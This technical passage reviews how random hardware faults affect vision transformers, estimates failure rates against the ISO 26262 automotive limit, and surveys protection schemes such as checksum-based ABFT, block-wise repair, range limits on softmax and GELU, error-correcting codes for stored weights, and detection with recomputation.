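These are upper estimates, because Zheng and colleagues repeated calculations that had already gone wrong, and other inputs may not trigger the defect. Even so, if one chip in a thousand has the mildest defect, the average over all chips is 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ wrong results per picture, more than ten million times the 2.8 × 10⁻¹² from radiation in the 1,000-FIT example.

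The sweeps cover this range of error rates but not this type of error, because permanent faults turn many values into zero instead of flipping one random bit. A defect also affects the same circuit every time, so its errors may recur at the same positions in every tile of a matrix and add up in a way that random flips do not. An accuracy curve from random flips can therefore give little more than the order of magnitude of the error rate at which a defective chip becomes useless.

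### The automotive limit

ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, sets a target of fewer than 10 FIT for dangerous random hardware failures at its strictest level. The target applies to a complete safety function such as emergency braking, including its sensors and controls, so a single AI chip may account for only part of the 10 FIT.

The GPU results of 0.7 to 1.9 FIT on random pictures are well below 10 FIT, and the 10.7 FIT on the pictures the model was least confident about is slightly above it. These rates may understate the risk in a car, because they leave out crashes, the beam missed the memory chips, and a camera at night or in fog may deliver many more low-confidence pictures than ImageNet contains. However, a wrong label usually lasts for one frame, and a car that processes many frames per second can often ignore it.

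Without a beam test, a designer has to multiply the chip's fault rate by an estimate of how often a fault matters, and the method behind that estimate can decide whether the chip passes. For a chip with 1,000 FIT, the measurements discussed earlier give:

| Source of the estimate | Chance that a fault changes the label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-T, flips in single operations (assuming 16-bit results) | 0.04% | 0.4 FIT |
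| DeiT-T, flips in a simulated array (AVF) | 0.91% | 9 FIT |
| DeiT-T, software flips in tensors | 9.95% | 100 FIT |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the networks differ and the Swin-T figure comes from a curve with many flips per image. But the two DeiT-T rows are for the same network, and one just meets the target while the other misses it by a factor of ten.

Voltage errors and defects cause much higher failure rates. At 100 pictures per second, a one-percentage-point drop in accuracy means 3,600 additional wrong labels per hour, or 3.6 trillion FIT. The mildest defect in the previous table would produce about 12,600 wrong results per hour. If one in 2,500 of these changed a label, as the Swin-T curve suggests, the chip would make about five wrong predictions per hour, or 5 billion FIT. Such a chip can meet the target only if something detects or corrects the errors before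 they reach the vehicle's controls.

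## Using the measurements to decide what to protect

An accuracy curve shows whether a network needs protection at a given chip's error rate, and vulnerability factors suggest which parts to protect first. Xue and colleagues used both to design a protection scheme for the four transformers in their 2023 paper. They aimed to keep the accuracy loss below 2% of the fault-free accuracy while adding at most 2% to the arithmetic.

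The second target nearly rules out triple modular redundancy, which Xue and colleagues had used in their Winograd study. This method runs two extra copies of each protected operation, so protecting 1% of the operations uses up the budget, and a single layer of ViT-B accounts for about 8%. The group therefore chose checksums for the matrix multiplications and range limits for softmax and GELU.

### How a checksum finds an error

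Algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT) compares two ways of calculating the same sum. Take a small matrix product:

A = (1, 2 / 3, 4)

B = (5, 6 / 7, 8)

A × B = (19, 22 / 43, 50)

The columns of A add up to 4 and 6, and the rows of B add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying the matching sums and adding the results gives 4 × 11 + 6 × 15 = 134. The four outputs also add up to 134, as they must if the product is correct.

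Suppose a fault turns the 22 into 30. The outputs now add up to 142, which is 8 too high, so the check fails. To find the wrong number, the program multiplies A by the row sums of B, which gives the correct row totals, 41 and 93. It then multiplies the column sums of A by B, which gives the correct column totals, 62 and 72. With the fault, the row totals are 49 and 93, and the column totals are 62 and 80. The first row and the second column are both 8 too high, so the error is where they cross, and subtracting 8 repairs it.

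The method is less reliable when several errors occur at once. If the 19 and the 50 both rise by 8, both row sums and both column sums are off by 8. The same would happen if the 22 and the 43 rose by 8, so the sums don't show which pair is wrong. If one output rises by 8 and another falls by 8, the total is still 134 and the first check misses both errors.

Multiplying two n by n matrices takes n³ multiply-add pairs. Xue and colleagues count n pairs for the first check and 2n² pairs for the repair. The first check also needs about 3n² plain additions to form the sums.

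A checksum tests the result whatever caused the error, so it can also catch the skipped steps and misplaced totals that control faults cause in a systolic array. It can't catch an input that was already wrong before the program computed the checksum, because the main calculation and the check then use the same wrong number.

### From whole products to blocks

The first feed-forward step in ViT-B multiplies a 197 by 768 table by a 768 by 3,072 matrix, which takes 465 million multiply-add pairs. If each pair has a 10⁻⁹ chance of error, the chance of at least one error in the product is:

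1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^465,000,000 ≈ 37%

Standard ABFT would start a repair of the whole product more than one time in three, and each repair would require about 2.5 million multiplications. At an error rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸, an average of nine errors occur in the product, which is usually too many to repair.

A block of 32 by 32 by 32 contains 32,768 pairs, so at an error rate of 10⁻⁹ per pair, its chance of an error is about 0.003%. The product divides into 16,128 such blocks. Even at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸, the chance that at least one of them has two errors is only about 0.3%, so nearly every error is alone in its block and easy to repair.

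The scheme of Xue and colleagues first checks the whole product. If that check fails, it checks every block, and then it repairs only the blocks that fail. An offline search picks the block size b with the lowest expected cost in multiplications:

cost = whole check + P(product wrong) × blocks × (b + P(block wrong) × 2b²)

Small blocks need many checks, while large blocks need more expensive repairs.

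The printed pseudo-code for this search appears to contain a mistake. The exponent in a block's chance of error should be the number of multiply-add pairs inside the block, b³, but the printed exponent is the number of blocks in the product. The table compares the two for the feed-forward product at an error rate of 10⁻⁹.

| Block size b | Number of blocks | Chance of an error in a block, using b³ | Same chance as printed | Expected extra multiplications, using b³ |
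|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 119,808 | 0.0004% | 0.012% | 713,000 |
| 32 | 16,128 | 0.003% | 0.0016% | 193,000 |
| 64 | 2,304 | 0.026% | 0.0002% | 57,000 |
| 128 | 288 | 0.21% | 0.00003% | 22,000 |
| 256 | 36 | 1.7% | 0.000004% | 33,000 |

With the printed exponent, larger blocks would seem less likely to contain an error, so the search would always choose the largest block available. But Xue and colleagues report that the best size was intermediate and shrank as the error rate rose. The b³ version matches this, with a best size of roughly 150 at an error rate of 10⁻⁹ and 85 at 10⁻⁸. The mistake is therefore probably in the printed exponent, not in the experiments.

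The cost formula also omits the storage or recalculation of partial totals. The blocks split each sum of 768 products into pieces, so checking a block requires its partial totals, which the chip has to store or calculate again.

### Choosing the products and testing the scheme

Xue and colleagues add protection one matrix product at a time. They rank the layers by vulnerability factor, then rank the matrix products within the most vulnerable layer in the same way. After protecting each product, they measure accuracy and total the added overhead, stopping when accuracy reaches the target or the overhead reaches its limit.

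The ranking probably matters less for ViT-B than it would seem from this procedure, because the model's layers have similar factors. Checking every matrix product also takes little compute. ViT-B's matrix products have about 24 million outputs, so summing them takes 0.14% as many additions as the network itself, and summing the inputs takes a similar number. The ranking becomes important only when errors are so frequent that repairs use up the budget.

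The researchers tested the scheme with the same operation-level injector. The networks recovered most of their accuracy even at error rates where the unprotected versions lost more than 50%. The scheme required more computation as the error rate rose, because more blocks needed repair. At very high rates even small blocks contained several errors, so the researchers switched to larger blocks and skipped repairs that would have failed.

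Layer-wise triple redundancy gave similar accuracy but required much more computation. Standard ABFT needed many more multiplications than the block-wise version and gave lower accuracy at every error rate. A third method runs its checks while a graphics processor's arithmetic units are idle. Xue and colleagues assumed that all of these checks fit into the idle time. Under that assumption, the method needed fewer additions than their own scheme, but it can repair only one error per matrix product.

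These overheads are counts of operations, and the overhead in running time can be much larger. Liu and colleagues cite earlier GPU versions of ABFT that slowed products of square matrices by about 20% and products of the elongated matrices in convolutional networks by more than 50%. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) reviews a more recent version that builds the checks into the GPU's multiplication routine and adds 8.89% to running time on average.

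### Range limits on softmax and GELU

The second half of the scheme costs only comparisons. A softmax output must lie between 0 and 1, so the program replaces anything outside that range with zero. GELU has no fixed upper limit, so Xue and colleagues recorded its smallest and largest outputs on sample images and set the limits to:

1.02 × smallest to 0.98 × largest

If the outputs ran from −0.17 to 10, the program would keep values between −0.173 and 9.8 and set the rest to zero, including the rare correct outputs above 9.8.

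With range limits alone, three of the four networks still had almost no accuracy at an error rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸. When combined with checksums, the limits helped more as the error rate rose, because they suppress large errors that the checksums fail to repair.

The softmax limit misses the softmax fault that seems most harmful. In the earlier example, a bit flip in the softmax total made every attention weight five times too large, but a typical weight would rise only from 0.5% to 2.5%, well inside the permitted range. *FT-Transformer* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a better test, checking that each row of weights adds up to 1, though its own scheme checks the total before the division. The scheme first subtracts the row's largest score from every score, so the largest term is e⁰ = 1 and the total must lie between 1 and the number of tokens. The largest scores in each part of the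 row give a tighter lower limit.

How well range limits work also depends on the number format. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) examined Ranger, a well-known method that clips each activation layer at the largest value it takes on sample data. In int8 convolutional networks, 91% of the limits were the ends of the int8 range, so clipping had almost no effect. The study concerned deliberate attacks, but the limits would be just as ineffective against random flips.

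### Whether range limits work on transformers

In floating point, output limits can remove the very large values that a flipped exponent bit produces. Gavarini and colleagues argue that these limits work less well on Swin than on convolutional networks, because a transformer has few activation functions between its fully connected layers and so few places to apply a limit. They also point out that a convolution dilutes an error by mixing the faulty value with its neighbours, while a fully connected layer does not. They did not measure the effect of output limits alone, so the claim rests only on their reasoning.

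They added limits on inputs and weights as well. Their program sets an out-of-range weight or input to zero and clips an out-of-range output to the nearest limit. The results for Swin-Tiny in FP32 were:

| Fault | Changed predictions without limits | Changed predictions with limits |
|---|---|---|
| Weight bit stuck at 0 or 1 | 2.49% | 0.00002% |
| Flipped bit in a layer output | 1.73% | 0.87% |

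Weights do not change after training, so their exact limits are known in advance and the weight check does not reduce accuracy. Layer outputs vary from image to image, and many harmful errors stay inside the normal range. Limits on the last layer had almost no benefit because its outputs are the class scores. The whole method slowed the network by 68.61% and reduced fault-free accuracy from 86.09% to 85.21%. Gavarini and colleagues attribute the slowdown to their high-level PyTorch code.

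In *Global Clipper*, Syed, Paulitsch and colleagues flipped one of the nine highest bits of FP32 values in DINO-DETR, a transformer that locates objects in pictures. On driving scenes, 6.0% of runs with a flipped layer output gave faulty detections. With limits on the values in the activation layers alone, the share was 5.7% to 6.3%, depending on the method. Adding limits to the linear layers inside the attention blocks reduced it to almost zero.

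Where the limits were placed mattered more than how many there were. In one test, 12% of detections were faulty. Limiting only the matrix that joins the attention heads reduced this to 2%, and also limiting the value matrix reduced it to 1%. This agrees with Xie and colleagues' language-model experiments, in which the joining matrix was among the most sensitive.

Replacing out-of-range values with zero can reduce accuracy, however. On Lite-DETR, a related detector, it lowered the accuracy score from 73 to 56 on one dataset, which was worse than leaving the flips uncorrected. Clipping values to the nearest limit in the linear layers, and using zeros only after activation functions, raised the score to 75. Some correct values probably exceeded the limits, and replacing a large correct value with zero does more harm than clipping it.

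### Ignoring errors that do little harm

Classical ABFT repairs every error it finds, although a network can tolerate most of them. *ApproxABFT* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2023) starts a repair only when the checksum is off by more than a threshold. In DeepViT-S, accuracy stayed close to normal as long as the outputs of a matrix product were off by less than 100 in total. At an error rate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, where accuracy was just starting to fall, most products were off by almost nothing.

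When several errors share a row and column and the program can't separate them, it sets all the suspect outputs to zero. This gave better accuracy than leaving the errors in place or replacing the outputs with an average. Compared with classical ABFT, the method reduced the extra computation by 82% at low error rates and 26% at high ones, and it improved accuracy by 3 to 73%. Zeros work better here than in Lite-DETR, presumably because the program uses them only where a checksum has found a large error.

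A single threshold on the total error can't distinguish one large error from many small ones with the same total. Xie and colleagues found that the two can do very different damage in language models, so *ReaLM* measures both the size and the frequency of the errors. It repairs a matrix product only when the combination is harmful for that part of the network. The added circuit increases the chip's area by 1.42% and its power by 1.79%, and the method used up to 35.83% less energy than earlier methods.

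*DRIFT* covers transformers that generate a picture by refining it over many steps. The chip runs the sensitive early steps at normal voltage and the rest at reduced voltage. When a checksum finds a large error, the chip copies the corresponding value from an earlier step instead of recalculating it. This method saved 36% of the energy on average with little loss of picture quality. A classifier processes each picture only once, so it has no earlier step to copy from. The closest equivalent is to replace the faulty value with zero.

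### Detecting an error and calculating again

*ALBERTA*, by Liu and colleagues, uses checksums only to detect errors. When a check fails, the program goes back to the last correct layer output and repeats the calculation. This works no matter how many outputs are wrong, and the program doesn't need to find them.

The researchers first tried running the most vulnerable layers twice. Catching 90% of the harmful errors took about 40% more computation in DeiT-base and about 49% more in DeiT-tiny, where reaching 99% would have taken another 45%. Checksums caught more than 99% with less than 0.2% extra computation, and repeating a calculation added less than 2% on average. The checksums of the weights never change, so the program can calculate them in advance.

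The networks ran in FP16, which makes the sums harder to compare. Floating-point addition rounds every result, so two correct ways of computing a sum can differ slightly. *V-ABFT* (2026) explains that a tolerance that is too small causes false alarms, while one that is too large hides real errors. Liu and colleagues calculated the checksums in 64-bit precision, recorded the differences in fault-free runs, and set a separate tolerance for each layer. The check missed 31 of the 3,890 flips that changed a prediction.

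The 99% figure again covers only errors that stay within each layer's normal range, on the assumption that range limits or the number format would handle the rest. It also excludes errors in the products QKᵀ and the weighted average of V, which make up about 4% of ViT-B's operations, because PyTorch's hooks do not reach them easily.

Two schemes from 2025 protect the attention scores, the softmax and the weighted average. Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos (2025), in *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers*, verify all three steps with a single check, which takes 5.3% more area and less than 1.9% more energy in hardware. Dai and colleagues protect the same steps on a GPU, which adds an average of 13.9% to the running time. They compute checksums over strips of eight numbers, which covered 92.5% of errors at an error rate of 10⁻⁷, compared with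 48% for a conventional checksum.

### Stored weights

Error-correcting codes (ECC) protect numbers in memory, but *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) notes that they don't protect the arithmetic. The usual code stores extra bits with each memory line, so it can correct one flipped bit per line and detect two. This takes 12.5% more memory for 64-bit lines or 7% more for 128-bit lines.

Ahmadilivani and colleagues found that this code kept ViT-Tiny and DeiT-Tiny accurate up to an error rate of 10⁻⁵ in their weights. This is because, by a rough calculation, about 1,800 of 182 million bits flip at that rate, but only about 0.7 of the 2.8 million 64-bit lines take two flips on average. The number of such lines grows with the square of the error rate, reaching about seven at 3 × 10⁻⁵.

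The researchers' alternative needs no extra memory. It copies the top exponent bit of each weight into the two lowest mantissa bits, which hardly affect the value. Before each run, the program compares the three copies and takes the majority. This triple redundancy covers only one of each weight's 32 bits, the one that the vulnerability measurements had identified as worth protecting. The networks remained usable at a bit-flip rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, and at 10⁻⁴ with both methods combined.

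Real memory faults are rarer but often come in groups. *RangeGuard* cites a study of 15,000 accelerators whose stacked memory (HBM2) averaged 35 errors per device per month. For a one-gigabyte device whose errors went uncorrected for a month, the error rate would be about 4 × 10⁻⁹ per bit. But a single faulty driver circuit in newer stacked memory can corrupt 32 neighbouring bits, which the usual error-correcting code cannot repair. *RangeGuard* instead uses the extra bits to record each number's range. After an error, it substitutes a typical value from that range, and it can handle up to 64 corrupted bits in a 32-byte block.

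### Schemes tuned to high error rates

The block-wise scheme suits a chip only if the chip makes errors often enough. In ViT-B's first feed-forward step, a product takes 465 million multiply-add pairs. Repeating it whenever it fails adds, on average, a fraction of that work equal to the chance of failure. This extra work stays within the 2% budget if the error rate is below about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ per multiply-add pair. Blocks, layer rankings and tolerance for small errors save work only above that rate.

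Radiation at ground level causes far fewer faults than that. Even at the 1,000 FIT assumed earlier, which is a high estimate, a fault occurs in about one picture in 360 billion. For such a chip, it would be enough to check each product once and repeat it if the check fails. Almost all the extra computation would come from the checks, so the offline search for a block size would be unnecessary.

False alarms then far outnumber real errors in floating-point networks. If each of DeiT-base's 50 layers raises one false alarm in 10,000 checks, the most that the strict tolerance in *ALBERTA* allows, up to 0.5% of pictures would trigger a repeat. That is more than a billion repeats for every real fault. The repeats take little compute, but an engineer could not use the alarms to find failing chips. The softmax check of Dai and colleagues has a false-alarm rate of 5.9%. Int8 networks avoid the problem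 because integer sums match exactly, provided the totals have enough bits not to overflow.

Chips at reduced voltage reach the error rates for which Xue and colleagues tuned their scheme, but their errors concentrate in the top bits. Fewer of these errors would be small enough to ignore, so the savings would probably be smaller than those *ApproxABFT* reports for random bit positions. On a defective chip, repeating a calculation on the same faulty circuit can give the same wrong answer, and so can triple redundancy if all three copies use that circuit. Liu and colleagues note that recovery then requires moving the work to another machine.

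For a safety case, adding a low-overhead error check can matter more than choosing between fault models. The earlier estimates for DeiT-T on a 1,000-FIT chip were 9 FIT from the simulated array and 100 FIT from software flips, and the automotive limit is 10 FIT. If a check caught 99% of the harmful errors, as in *ALBERTA*, the estimates would fall to 0.09 and 1 FIT, both below the limit. This assumes the check would catch the same share of errors from register faults, which Liu and colleagues did not test, and it leaves out faults that crash the chip.
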